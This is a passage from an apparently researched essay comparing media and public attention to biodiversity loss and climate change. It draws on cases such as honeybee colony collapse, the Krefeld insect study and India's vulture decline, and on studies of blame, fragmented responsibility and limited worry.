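Liu and colleagues suspected that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In follow-up experiments, they asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern changed. Some 73% of those shown the lake data saw one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher than those who didn't.

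The illusion may not be the whole explanation. Participants had just read about the tradition of skating on the lake, so some may have responded to the loss of skating rather than to the shape of the data. The researchers accept in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their own account on Springer Nature Communities, that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a role. They did not test whether the impression lasted or measure whether anyone acted differently afterwards, though they leave the question about behavior to future work.

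The result also complicates the case for a single metric. Average temperature is the best-known climate metric, yet a local record of ice made a stronger impression. There are plenty of similar yes-or-no facts about wildlife, such as whether swallows nested in a barn each spring, though nobody has repeated the experiment with them. Extinction is also a yes-or-no fact, but for a species like the curlew it is confirmed 30 years late. The declines that come before it, which make up most of biodiversity loss, look much more like the temperature graph.

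### The bees that vanished

Some declines have become news. In the autumn of 2006, honeybee colonies began to disappear from American hives. The Breakthrough Institute's *An Environmental Journalist's Lament* reports that more than a third of commercially managed hives collapsed, in 36 states. Scientists called this "colony collapse disorder", and the media reported it widely. Bees pollinate about a third of the country's crops, so people worried about their food supply.

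Colony collapse had a starting date, a large number, a popular animal and a threat to food, which is almost everything an editor could want. It lacked a known cause, but the name let people discuss the problem as one thing and let journalists return to it later. Scripps News' *Bee Colony Collapse Disorder One Of Summer's Big Stories* describes a week in which several major outlets covered dying bees, though the bees had been dying for years and it was unclear why the story had come back.

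Honeybees are a strange symbol of disappearing wildlife, however, because they are livestock. Beekeepers replace the colonies they lose, which nobody does for wild bumblebees. *Reproductive Senescence in Drones of the Honey Bee* cites reports that American beekeepers lose an average of 40.5% of their colonies every year, yet the number of managed colonies has stayed largely stable over the past decade because of these replacements.

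Attention to honeybees did not spread far to other pollinators. Smith and Saunders (2016), in *Honey bees*, collected 151 stories about pollinators from nine years of online newspapers in Australia, where the honeybee is not native. Only 15% mentioned native bees as pollinators, and 17% mentioned pollinators other than bees.

Even in the United States, coverage may have been smaller than people remember. In *No buzz for bees*, Althaus, Berenbaum and colleagues (2021) searched about 10 million stories that The New York Times, The Washington Post and four news agencies published from 2007 to 2019, the years just after colony collapse became famous. They found 137,086 that referred to climate change and 679 that referred to declines in pollinators, or about 200 to one. The 679 amount to fewer than nine stories per outlet per year. The search may have missed reports about dying hives that never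 discussed pollinators as a group, and pollinators are only a small part of biodiversity, so this ratio is not comparable with the eightfold gap in newspaper coverage. But it suggests that a famous event can get little coverage in everyday news.

Newspapers also ran climate stories mainly in their front sections and pollinator stories mostly in the science and back pages. In *Pollinators not getting the 'buzz' they need in news coverage* (Chamberlain, 2021), May Berenbaum, an entomologist who worked on the study, said that pollinator decline doesn't make a simple story with "one bad guy and an easy solution".

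### How Krefeld became news

German insects had been declining for decades before the public noticed. Schmid and Steidle (2020), in *Insektensterben* ("insect die-off"), trace how this changed. In 2013, members of an entomological society in Krefeld, in western Germany, published a short, dry article in their own journal, and few people outside the field noticed it. They had trapped flying insects at two sites in a nature reserve in 1989 and again in 2013, and the total weight had fallen by more than 75%.

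In May 2017 *Science* ran an article about the Krefeld data, "Where have all the insects gone?" A larger study followed in October, covering 63 protected areas over 27 years. Entomologists trapped insects in tents of netting that funnel them upwards into a bottle, then weighed the catch. The average catch fell from about 10 grams a day in 1989 to 2.5 grams in 2016. Within days of the study's publication, the weekly *Die Zeit* put the chancellor on its cover with a moth over her mouth and accused politicians of silence.

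The headline figure was almost the same in 2013 and 2017, so a shocking number was not enough by itself to draw attention. The later study's far better data don't explain why the story took off when it did. idw's *Unstatistik des Monats* (2017), a column on misused statistics, criticized German media for having already reported in August, based on two traps, that 80% of the country's insects had vanished. Schmid and Steidle think the attention from *Science* made the difference.

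The decline that became famous was also steeper than the wider evidence suggests. A 2020 analysis of 166 long-term studies, which Schmid and Steidle cite, found that land insects were declining by 9% a decade worldwide, and considerably faster in Europe. At 9% a decade, they would decline by about 22% over 27 years.

Felgentreff, Buchholz and Straka (2022), in *Interest in insect die-off and intention for action using Google trends*, found that German searches for "Insektensterben" (insect die-off) peaked just after the October study and stayed significantly higher for the next six months. Six months is a long time for a scientific paper to hold public attention, but short compared with the decline it described. Searches for "insect hotel", "bee friendly" and "bee meadow" also rose over the summers from 2017 to 2019, which suggests that more people intended to help insects in their gardens.

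Some of that later rise may have come from a campaign in Bavaria. Early in 2019, about 1.7 million people, roughly 18% of eligible voters, signed a petition for a law to protect biodiversity, and the state parliament passed the law that summer. The organisers had two weeks to collect the signatures, so journalists had a deadline and a running total to report. The Krefeld study probably helped by making insect decline familiar, but nobody knows how many people would have signed without it.

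The petition's slogan was "Save the bees". Schmid and Steidle object that this narrowed a problem affecting tens of thousands of insect species to the honeybee, a domestic animal that can harm wild bees by competing with them and spreading disease. They have a point about the biology, but the slogan worked politically, and the petition's demands went well beyond beekeeping. The Freshwater Blog's *Insect declines in Germany* (2019) describes the campaign as calling for a shift to less intensive, organic-led farming.

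### India's vultures

Few people noticed at first when India's vultures began to disappear. The country had at least 40 million of them at the beginning of the 1990s. Between 1992 and 2007, the populations of three species fell by 97% to 99.9%, which Mongabay-India calls the fastest decline ever reported in a bird.

The vultures' decline drew little notice partly because the birds were too common to count. Open Magazine's *The Day of the Vulture* explains that dead ones were hard to see because vultures usually die in trees or secluded places. Most people also disliked vultures and found them a nuisance. Distillations' *Poison Pill* (2019) quotes the biologist Munir Virani recalling that they caused 35% of the bird strikes on aircraft at New Delhi's airport and nested on parked cars.

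The cause took years to find. Vibhu Prakash, who had counted 353 nesting pairs in Keoladeo National Park in the 1980s, found only half as many in 1996. The Indian press ran some stories. India Environment Portal's *What's eating the vulture?* (1999) reported the decline and said nobody knew the reason, though some experts blamed pesticides. Some villagers suspected that Americans had taken the birds. Researchers did not show until 2004 that the cause was diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that farmers had been giving to cattle since about 1994. Vultures that ate the carcass of a recently treated animal died of kidney failure.

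The loss seems to have been very costly for people. Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in under an hour, and without them carcasses lay rotting in the open or ended up in rivers, while dogs and rats fed on the remains. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated the effect on human deaths:

1. They had no old counts of vultures by district, so they used maps of the birds' range to divide districts into those that had probably had many vultures and those that had probably had few.
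2. They compared death rates in 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005. Until 1993, the two groups followed similar trends.
3. After 1994, death rates rose in the districts that had been good for vultures, relative to the others. In 2000–2005 the difference was 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people a year, an increase of 4.7%.

Frank and Sudarshan calculate that this amounts to 104,386 extra deaths a year, or about 500,000 over five years. The effect was larger in places with more livestock, as one would expect if carcasses were the problem. Sales of rabies vaccine also rose sharply after 1996.

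Many people probably died because the vultures disappeared, but the total could be well below half a million. India's registers recorded only about half of all deaths, and the estimate depends on how one adjusts for other differences between states. Two alternative methods gave 1.26 and 0.40 extra deaths per 1,000 instead of 0.48. When Frank and Sudarshan included 324 districts, many with incomplete records, and kept their preferred adjustment for state trends, the estimate fell to 0.26 and was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate for towns, where many people live close to carcass dumps, stayed large.

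Nobody could have reported that total in the 1990s. Death certificates don't mention vultures, and a child's rabies or a man's illness from contaminated water would have seemed unrelated to birds. An earlier study, cited by Mongabay-India, attributed 47,300 rabies deaths between 1992 and 2006 to the increase in dogs. The BBC reported the larger estimate in July 2024, some 30 years after the collapse, in *How decline of Indian vultures led to 500,000 human deaths* (Biswas, 2024).

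Some responses didn't require public attention. India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, two years after scientists identified the drug as the cause of the country's vulture decline, and governments had earlier restricted DDT and whaling once it was clear that they were causing declines. But many farmers kept using diclofenac illegally, and India's vultures never recovered.

### What the cases had

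| Case | Date | Number | Animal | Cause known at the time | Human cost | Wide attention at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony collapse | Autumn 2006 | Over a third of US commercial hives | Popular | No | Feared, for food | Yes |
| Krefeld study | October 2017 | 75% | Mostly obscure insects | Disputed | Indirect, through pollination | Yes |
| Bavarian petition | Two weeks in 2019 | Count of signatures | Popular | Farming, according to campaigners | Indirect, through pollination | Yes |
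| India's vultures | None | Mainly local counts | Familiar but disliked | Not until 2004 | Very large but unseen | Little |

The cases that got wide attention all had a date and a number that was easy to repeat, but not all had a known cause. Scientists could not explain colony collapse when it became famous, and the mystery may even have helped, although the equally mysterious disappearance of vultures got little notice. Whether people could imagine a harm mattered more than whether it happened. Americans worried about a food shortage that has not come, while few Indians connected the deaths around them with the missing birds.

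Four cases can't show which factor matters most, especially as they differ in other ways. American and German newspapers in the 2000s and 2010s worked differently from Indian ones in the 1990s, and the Krefeld entomologists had the help of a leading scientific journal. The honeybee's popularity also can't be separated from its economic value. But the comparison makes it less likely that people ignore declines simply because the declines aren't serious enough, because the vultures' collapse was by far the deadliest for humans and got the least attention.

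### Happening and being recognised

People could see signs of the vultures' collapse. LifeGate's *The tale of the disappearing vultures* recounts that villagers complained to Prakash about rotting carcasses in the fields and told him that the birds were disappearing. At one dump in Rajasthan, the number of dogs rose from about 100 to over 1,200. But a pack of dogs at a dump looks like a problem with dogs. For people to feel any of this as an event, someone had to connect it with the loss of vultures and explain why the birds were dying.

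German drivers once had to keep cleaning dead insects off their windscreens in summer, and later hardly needed to. Schmid and Steidle argue that this could have made the decline in insects obvious to everyone long before the Krefeld study. But the change was too gradual to have a date, and most people like a clean windscreen, so they had little reason to see it as a loss until the study gave them one.

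Extreme weather went through a similar change. Floods and heatwaves happened long before global warming, and for most of the twentieth century people didn't see them as signs of it. Scientists now estimate how climate change altered the odds of a particular event, a method known as attribution. They run climate models many times, with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added, and count how often weather that extreme occurs. If a heatwave has a 1% chance each year without those gases and a 5% chance with them, climate change has made it five times as likely. An early attribution study, in 2004, concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. Scientists now often publish such estimates within days or weeks, while the event is still in the news.

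Attribution studies let journalists link a heatwave to climate change, though French coverage of the 2025 heatwaves suggests they don't always do so. There is no equally quick way to link a local loss of wildlife to the global decline. When people do notice a disaster for nature, such as coral bleaching or an oil spill, they often see it as part of another problem.

Conservationists can create events by publishing reports, but these have to compete with the day's other news. On 6 May 2019, the day IPBES released its figure of a million threatened species, the Duchess of Sussex had a baby. *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat* (Niranjan, 2019) reports that the birth kept the IPBES assessment off the next day's front pages of all but two British national newspapers. Worldwide, people searched for the duchess 31 times as often as for biodiversity. The launch was still successful for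 a biodiversity report, as IPBES counted more than 20,000 articles in 45 languages.

The explanation that extinctions are rarely felt as events only partly fits the timing of the attention gap. The gap opened in 2000, four years before the study of the 2003 heatwave, so formal attribution of weather events to climate change cannot have started it. Journalists may have linked weather to the climate more loosely before then, and many of the events that matched peaks in coverage were conferences and reports, which need no attribution. The explanation fits the gap's continuous growth from 2003 better, since that growth coincided with the European heatwave and, two years later, Hurricane Katrina. But the pattern was similar in Britain, Canada and the United States, and those disasters did not affect all three countries equally.

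## Who is held responsible for the loss of species

May Berenbaum's complaint that pollinator decline lacks a single villain applies to most biodiversity loss. Some people think this is why the public responds to it so weakly. Their argument runs:

1. People respond less strongly to a harm when they can't identify anyone who caused it.
2. Biodiversity loss has many causes and no main culprit.
3. So people respond less strongly to biodiversity loss than they would if someone were clearly to blame.

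The second premise describes fragmented responsibility, in which many actors and causes contribute to a harm and none accounts for most of it. The argument explains why biodiversity loss draws less attention than climate change only with the added premise that climate change has an identifiable culprit.

### Does a culprit make people care?

The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff argued in *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012) that people's moral intuitions react strongly to someone who means to do harm, but only weakly to harm that nobody intended, such as the side effects of driving to work. Their example was climate change. If they are right, the lack of intent should reduce attention to both climate change and biodiversity loss.

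Most experiments on the environment compare harm from people with harm from nature. Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues (2004), in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*, found that people in the Netherlands would pay significantly more to correct problems that humans had caused than those with natural causes. Psychologists call this the outrage effect.

Shreedhar and Mourato (2019), in *Experimental evidence on the impact of biodiversity conservation videos on charitable donations*, looked for the same effect using wildlife and real money. At the London School of Economics, 377 people watched a short video about bats, lions or both, then decided how much of £25 to give to an African wildlife charity. One person in each session, drawn at random, received whatever they had chosen to keep. Some videos included an extra line and photograph about hunting and illegal trade, and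 people who saw those versions gave about £2 more on average. The addition made donors more generous but did not significantly increase their number. Lions seemed to increase the number of donors rather than the amount they gave, since 93% of those who saw the basic lion video gave something, compared with 80% for bats. *Seeing red but acting green*, a summary of the research, reports that showing the human causes also made people angrier, sadder and more interested.

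The £2 effect looks unreliable. Another group saw the same line about hunting and could also have their names published as donors, but they did not give significantly more than people who saw the basic videos. The experiment also doesn't test the first premise, because it compared a video that named a human cause with one that didn't. A test would need to compare a video blaming a single company with one blaming thousands of farmers.

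Human causes can even make people less generous. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues described a fictitious disaster to 76 people, varying its cause, and asked 219 others about two real disasters. People gave more after natural disasters, such as droughts, than after those caused by people, according to the researchers' summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *Donations to Disaster Victims*. Donors may give less to victims of a war because they partly blame them for the fighting, but that reason doesn't apply to seals harmed by an oil spill.

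In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), 1,002 Americans read stories about harm, such as one in which a climber died because of a faulty harness. They assigned less punishment to a character who caused a death with others than to one who caused it alone, whether or not the killing was intentional. The difference disappeared when an attempt failed and nobody died. The researchers conclude that people think each member of a group caused less of the harm.

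This only partly supports the first premise, because people rated what one character deserved, not how much the death mattered. Suppose people think a lone killer deserves six points of punishment and each of three joint killers deserves five. Each member of the group would receive less punishment than the lone killer, but the total would be 15 points instead of six.

*Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* found that people punished a group of three as harshly as an individual in some economic games. In another game, they punished less as the number of rule-breakers rose. This may be because players saw the three as a unit and the rule-breakers in the other game as separate people. If so, the number of culprits may matter less than whether people can think of them as one body, such as "the oil industry".

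Blaming a visible company may also relieve people's own guilt. Rothschild and Keefer (2017), in *A Cleansing Fire*, found that people who felt guiltier were more outraged when companies did harm. A driver who feels bad about using petrol can be angry with an oil company, but people who feel bad about deforestation may not be able to name a soy trader to blame.

### From a forest to a supermarket chicken

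Soy shows how responsibility can divide. Suppose someone clears 100 hectares of forest in Brazil, grazes cattle there for a few years and then sells the land. Using typical yields, the rest of the chain might look like this:

1. A farmer buys the land and grows about 300 tonnes of soybeans a year.
2. A trading company mixes them with beans from many other farms and loads them onto a ship. If the ship carries 60,000 tonnes, this farm has supplied 0.5% of the cargo.
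3. A European mill presses out the oil, and a feed company mixes the remaining meal with wheat or maize.
4. A poultry farmer buys the feed. One chicken eats about a kilogram of soy meal, which takes roughly four square metres of land to grow.
5. A shopper buys the chicken, and the label doesn't mention soy.

The person who cleared the forest is the most obvious culprit, but did so because there were buyers for the land. The farmer didn't fell the trees, the trader bought very little from this farm, and the shopper's share of the land, four square metres, would make no difference to a jaguar. The government may have permitted the clearing or failed to stop it.

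Campaigners can sometimes find a culprit even in a long supply chain. A few trading companies handle much of Brazil's soy exports, and in April 2006 Greenpeace traced soy from cleared land in the Amazon, through the American trader Cargill, to chicken in European branches of McDonald's. By July, the main traders had agreed not to buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon. Gibbs and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of soy expansion there had replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, and only about 1% by 2014. But campaigners had to investigate before they could name a culprit, and the agreement covered only soy from the Amazon.

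The second premise also describes the actors better than it describes the causes. Farming causes much habitat loss, and *Food System Impacts on Biodiversity Loss* (Benton et al., 2021), a report for the think tank Chatham House, lists it as a threat to 24,000 of the 28,000 species then known to be at risk of extinction. One could reasonably call food production the main culprit. But the world has some 600 million farms, and people who want coal mining to end do not want farming to end.

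### Billions of people also burn fuel

One objection is that climate change has billions of culprits too. Rudiak-Gould (2015), in *The Social Life of Blame in the Anthropocene*, argues that people can use climate change to blame everyone, no one or a chosen few. No company dominates emissions either. Saudi Aramco, the largest producer in 2024, accounted for 4.3% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

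Most global warming comes through one physical mechanism, and a fairly small industry supplies the fuel that billions of people burn, so their emissions can be traced to the same few companies. Species loss has causes as different as trawling, rats on islands and soy farming, which have no common supplier.

In 2013 the researcher Richard Heede released Carbon Majors, a database that assigns emissions to producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. For each fossil fuel company, it multiplies the amount of fuel produced by the carbon each unit releases when burned, then adds emissions from the company's own operations. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 70% of all fossil fuel and cement CO2 since 1750 to 178 producers, and over half of the 2024 total to 32 companies.

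These figures depend on whom one chooses to blame. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers using the products, so one could instead assign the same tonne of CO2 to a driver or an electricity company. The five largest state-owned producers accounted for 18% of the 2024 total, while ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, the companies people usually think of, together accounted for 5.5%.

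Even so, lawyers, politicians and journalists can use the database to name specific emitters. It provided a basis for a New York law requiring fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion towards the costs of climate change. A Peruvian farmer used its data in a lawsuit against the German energy company RWE. A court dismissed his case in May 2025 but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for harm from climate change. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 17 of the 20 largest emitters belong to countries that opposed a plan for phasing out fossil fuels at the 2025 climate summit.

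Carbon Majors appeared 13 years after the gap in newspaper coverage opened, so it can't have caused the gap. The industry was visible much earlier, though. Oil and coal companies campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol in the late 1990s, and President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001. But newspapers may have covered the dispute over the treaty more than the companies responsible for emissions.

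### Looking for the biodiversity majors

Biodiversity has no equivalent of Carbon Majors. The closest attempt is probably *Evaluating the biodiversity commitments of Earth's keystone corporations*, which identifies 180 companies in highly environmentally damaging industries dominated by a few firms. Of these companies, 79% had made some kind of pledge on biodiversity, but only 13% had made one detailed enough for outsiders to check. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Keystone actors* (2026), Carl Folke, who led an earlier study of such companies, welcomes this as a step from identifying their influence to assessing their responsibility. But the new study assesses pledges and doesn't estimate what share of the world's biodiversity loss each company caused.

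Researchers have estimated the biodiversity impacts of some individual companies. Carbon Pulse's *Report estimates Australian companies with biggest biodiversity impacts* (2026) describes a ranking of Australian companies by their direct impact on extinction risk, expressed in terms of land conversion. Biodiversity footprints also exist for companies on the world's stock markets, but Altiorem's *Assessment of the biodiversity impacts and dependencies of globally listed companies* advises investors to use them to decide where to look first, not for formal reporting.

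Responsibility for species loss is hard to assign, in large part because the damage depends on where goods are produced. To know how much damage a tonne of soy did, researchers would have to trace it back to its field. Fewer than 1% of public companies disclose their impacts on biodiversity, according to an IPBES assessment of business reported by GMA Network in February 2026.

### What environmental students think the causes are

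It could also be harder to blame anyone if experts and students disagreed about the causes. Kleespies, Hahn-Klimroth and Dierkes (2024), in *Perceptions of biodiversity loss among future decision-makers in 37 countries*, asked 4,441 environmental students to rate how much each factor on a list contributes to biodiversity loss, from 1 (minor impact) to 5 (major impact). The list included the five main drivers and some plausible-sounding factors that have little or no global effect, such as the internet and traffic noise. A computer program grouped similar sets of answers into eight patterns. The last column shows how much higher students rated the main drivers, on average, than the minor factors.

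| Pattern | Climate change | Overexploitation | Invasive species | Habitat loss | Pollution | Lead over minor factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
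| 7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

Patterns 5 and 6, in which students recognised all five drivers, were the most common. Pattern 1, in which students played down climate change, was the rarest. Students with pattern 5 also rated the minor factors about 3.9 on average, so some of them may think everything harms nature. Pattern 7, in which students dismissed invasive species, was less common in countries with many invasive species.

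Future specialists thus mostly agree on the causes, so if they don't blame anyone, ignorance or disagreement about the causes is probably not the reason. But neither they nor the experts single out one cause. Kleespies and colleagues note that IPBES ranks invasive species last of the five drivers and WWF ranks them third, while IUCN associates them with most extinctions. These assessments differ partly because IUCN's finding concerns past extinctions, many of which happened on islands where people had introduced rats or cats, while the other two rankings concern wider declines.

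The survey can't show what the general public believes, because lecturers in environmental subjects passed it on to their students, who could choose whether to answer. Some countries also had fewer than 30 participants. The questionnaire named every driver, so the answers don't show which ones students would think of unprompted. It had no question about who was responsible, so a student who gave habitat loss a 5 might blame farmers, governments, shoppers or nobody.

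### A treaty for wetlands and another for whales

Governments have divided up responsibility for biodiversity too. Climate policy has one main treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which countries negotiated both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The Convention on Biological Diversity is the broadest of eight global agreements on living things whose secretariats coordinate their work. Among the others are:

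- the whaling convention of 1946
- the Ramsar Convention on wetlands of 1971
- CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species
- the 1979 convention on migratory species

Regional organisations set many of the fishing quotas, and a separate convention restricts long-lasting pollutants such as DDT.

The environment ministry usually represents a government at biodiversity summits, while the agriculture ministry pays farm subsidies and the transport ministry builds roads. If a change in subsidies causes skylarks to decline, the environment minister has to explain the decline but may have had no say in the change. Responsibility is also divided between countries. So many governments had promised to protect the slender-billed curlew that no single one had clearly failed when it died out.

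But climate policy also involves several ministries, and shipping and aviation have separate UN agencies. A narrow treaty can even help in assigning blame, since it is easier to tell whether a country has allowed illegal ivory trade than whether it has done enough for nature. Most biodiversity agreements also date from well before 2000, so the division among them doesn't explain why the gap in attention opened when it did.

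### Blame without attention, and attention without blame

If having someone to blame attracts attention, threats to biodiversity with an obvious culprit should get more of it than those without one. Jarić, Bellard and colleagues (2020), in *Societal attention toward extinction threats*, found that web pages in France, Germany and the United Kingdom mentioned endangered species together with climate change more often than with invasive species, although invasive species have apparently caused more extinctions so far. One reason may be that it is hard to blame anyone alive for an invasion such as that of rats that reached an island on a sailing ship. But Jarić and colleagues suggest other reasons, including people's direct experience of the climate. The evidence from French news is mixed. Broadcasters often mention pollution, which tends to have an identifiable polluter, but they rarely mention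 overexploitation, even though fishing fleets are also easy to identify.

Commercial whaling had about as clear a culprit as any threat to wildlife. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union and Japan were doing most of the killing. "Save the whales" became one of the best-known slogans of the environmental movement. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling, and the ban took effect a few years later.

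People knew who was killing the whales decades before the mass campaign to save them began in the 1970s. Whaling fleets were already taking tens of thousands a year in the 1930s, and the catch peaked in the 1960s. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released a record of humpback whale songs, which sold very well. In 1975 Greenpeace activists filmed themselves in small boats between a Soviet whaling ship and its prey, and television stations broadcast the footage. Most countries could also stop whaling at little cost by then, because vegetable oils had largely replaced whale oil. Knowing whom to blame therefore can't alone explain why attention rose in the 1970s. It probably helped once people cared about whales, because campaigners knew which ships to follow.

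People could name DDT more easily than they could name a culprit, because several companies made it, governments sprayed it from aircraft, and farmers and households used it too. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson described robins dying after spraying and warned that pesticides could harm people. Chemical companies attacked the book, which gave reporters a conflict to cover and made the industry look more like a villain. Later in the decade, scientists linked DDT to thin eggshells in birds of prey such as the peregrine falcon. In 1972 the United States banned most uses of DDT, without having to decide which of its many users were most to blame.

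Fear for human health may have mattered more than blame, since people had DDT in their food and bodies. A more recent experiment, *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support*, found that people became more supportive of policies to conserve wildlife when they were told about this link. They were told both that humans were at fault and that the damage could make them ill, so, as with DDT, either blame or fear for their health could have changed their minds.

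Diclofenac, which killed India's vultures, was a single chemical with known manufacturers. That probably made it easier to ban, but saving the vultures never became a cause the way saving the whales did.

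## Other explanations, and which ones hold up

Biodiversity loss may get less attention than climate change because the word "biodiversity" is too obscure, or because biodiversity scientists organised too late. Climate change may also have benefited from opponents who kept it in the news by disputing it, and it may have taken attention that biodiversity would otherwise have had. These explanations have little to do with how people experience nature or whom they blame for its decline.

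### An unfamiliar word

Many people don't know what biodiversity means. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* (Eylering, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 261 German adults online. About half said they knew the term and its meaning, 30% had heard of it without knowing what it meant, and 20% had never heard of it. The questionnaire used the plainer phrase *biologische Vielfalt* ("biological diversity"), so fewer people would probably have known the technical word *Biodiversität*.

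But people knew little about global warming at first either. The polling company Gallup (2025) has asked Americans how well they understand it since 1992, when 11% answered "very well" and 44% answered "not very well" or "not at all". The share answering "very well" was still only 15% in 2001, just after the gap in newspaper coverage opened, and it reached 30% in 2025. Newspapers evidently increased their coverage of climate change before the public understood it well.

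People can also worry about biodiversity without knowing the word. When Gallup asked about the "extinction of plant and animal species" in 2025, 40% of Americans said they worried about it a great deal, the same share as for climate change. Keyword searches miss articles that never use the word "biodiversity", so its obscurity may have widened the measured gap in coverage more than the real one. But obscurity can't explain why the gap opened, because the word was no better known in the 1990s, when the two problems got about equal coverage.

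### A late start

Governments set up the IPCC on climate change in 1988 and IPBES on biodiversity in 2012. Such panels can attract attention because their reports condense thousands of studies into a few findings, governments approve the summaries, and journalists know the publication dates in advance.

Legagneux and colleagues, like Sandra Díaz, suggested that the IPCC's head start was one cause of the gap. They noted that climate coverage began to grow only 10 to 15 years after the panel was created. If IPBES followed the same schedule, biodiversity coverage would take off between 2022 and 2027. The recent rise in biodiversity coverage in French broadcasting fits this prediction, but much of it accompanied news about heat, and France is only one country.

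A panel is not enough by itself, since the IPCC published major reports in 1990 and 1995 without opening a gap in attention between climate change and biodiversity. Biodiversity also had a large assessment before IPBES existed, the UN-launched Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. It was the work of more than 1,300 experts and came out in 2005, but there was no lasting rise in newspaper coverage of biodiversity. However, it was a single exercise, while the IPCC has reported repeatedly to governments negotiating over climate change.

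IPBES also has less money than the IPCC, according to a 2017 article that Legagneux and colleagues cite. A poorer panel can do less to publicise its work, but journalists contact biodiversity and climate scientists about equally often, and the 2019 IPBES report still got worldwide coverage. Low attention may also be a cause of the low funding, because governments are more willing to pay for panels on subjects voters already care about.

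### The argument over global warming

For years, people who denied or doubted that humans were warming the planet gave journalists a conflict to report. Sceptics often publicised their work with press releases, and many newspapers, trying to be balanced, quoted them alongside climate scientists. A new finding could so produce one story about the research and another about the objections to it. By contrast, hardly anyone campaigned to persuade the public that species were not declining.

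A dispute can attract coverage without increasing concern. In November 2009, hackers released emails between climate scientists, and sceptics presented them as evidence of fraud. By March 2010, 48% of Americans thought the news exaggerated global warming, the highest share in Gallup's records. Only 28% worried about it a great deal, down from 41% in 2007. The recession probably contributed to the fall in concern. But the dispute could help explain why climate change got so much coverage even when many people doubted it.

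Climate change still divides Americans along party lines more than extinction does. In 2025, 70% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, a difference of 62 percentage points. For extinction, the figures were 55% and 20%, a difference of 35 points.

The dates fit this explanation fairly well, because the fight over the Kyoto Protocol peaked between 1997 and 2001. It is less clear why coverage followed a similar pattern in Britain and Canada, where scepticism had less political influence than in the United States. However, newspapers in both countries did report on the American dispute.

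Biodiversity has had political fights too. Around 1990, American loggers and conservationists fought in the courts and in Congress over forests where the northern spotted owl lived, and the owl became national news. If such disputes produced much of the biodiversity coverage of the 1990s, their fading could help explain why that coverage later fell behind coverage of climate change. This is only a guess without a count of how many articles came from these disputes.

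### Whether climate takes biodiversity's place

Eylering and colleagues also looked at what people think of when they hear about biodiversity loss. In September 2021, they gave 130 of their participants one minute to write down whatever the phrase brought to mind. These were the commonest answers:

| Answer | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Species loss | 38 |
| Climate change | 16 |
| Plant | 15 |
| Insect | 13 |
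| Bee | 12 |

"Land use change" and "invasive species" were not among the common answers, although nine people wrote "monoculture". The researchers suggest that people probably substituted climate change because they had difficulty telling it apart from biodiversity loss.

The answers don't clearly support that reading. Climate change is one of the five drivers of biodiversity loss, so anyone who wrote it had named a real cause. In 11 of the 16 cases the same person also wrote "species loss", so they had not replaced one problem with the other. Climate was also unusually prominent in Germany that month. Floods had killed more than 180 people there in July, and a national election was under way. The study still suggests that people think of climate change more readily than of any other cause of biodiversity loss, which could lead them to expect climate policy to solve more of the problem than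 it can.

Concern about climate change could also displace concern about biodiversity loss if people can only worry about so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber called this limit a "finite pool of worry". Research found that concern about climate change weakened during the recession that began in 2008, and the Covid pandemic later provided another test of the idea.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly, and the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for Covid. But people talked about it less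 on Twitter, where the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as Covid took up more of their attention, people in the United States, Italy and China paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be limited, but found little evidence that worry is.

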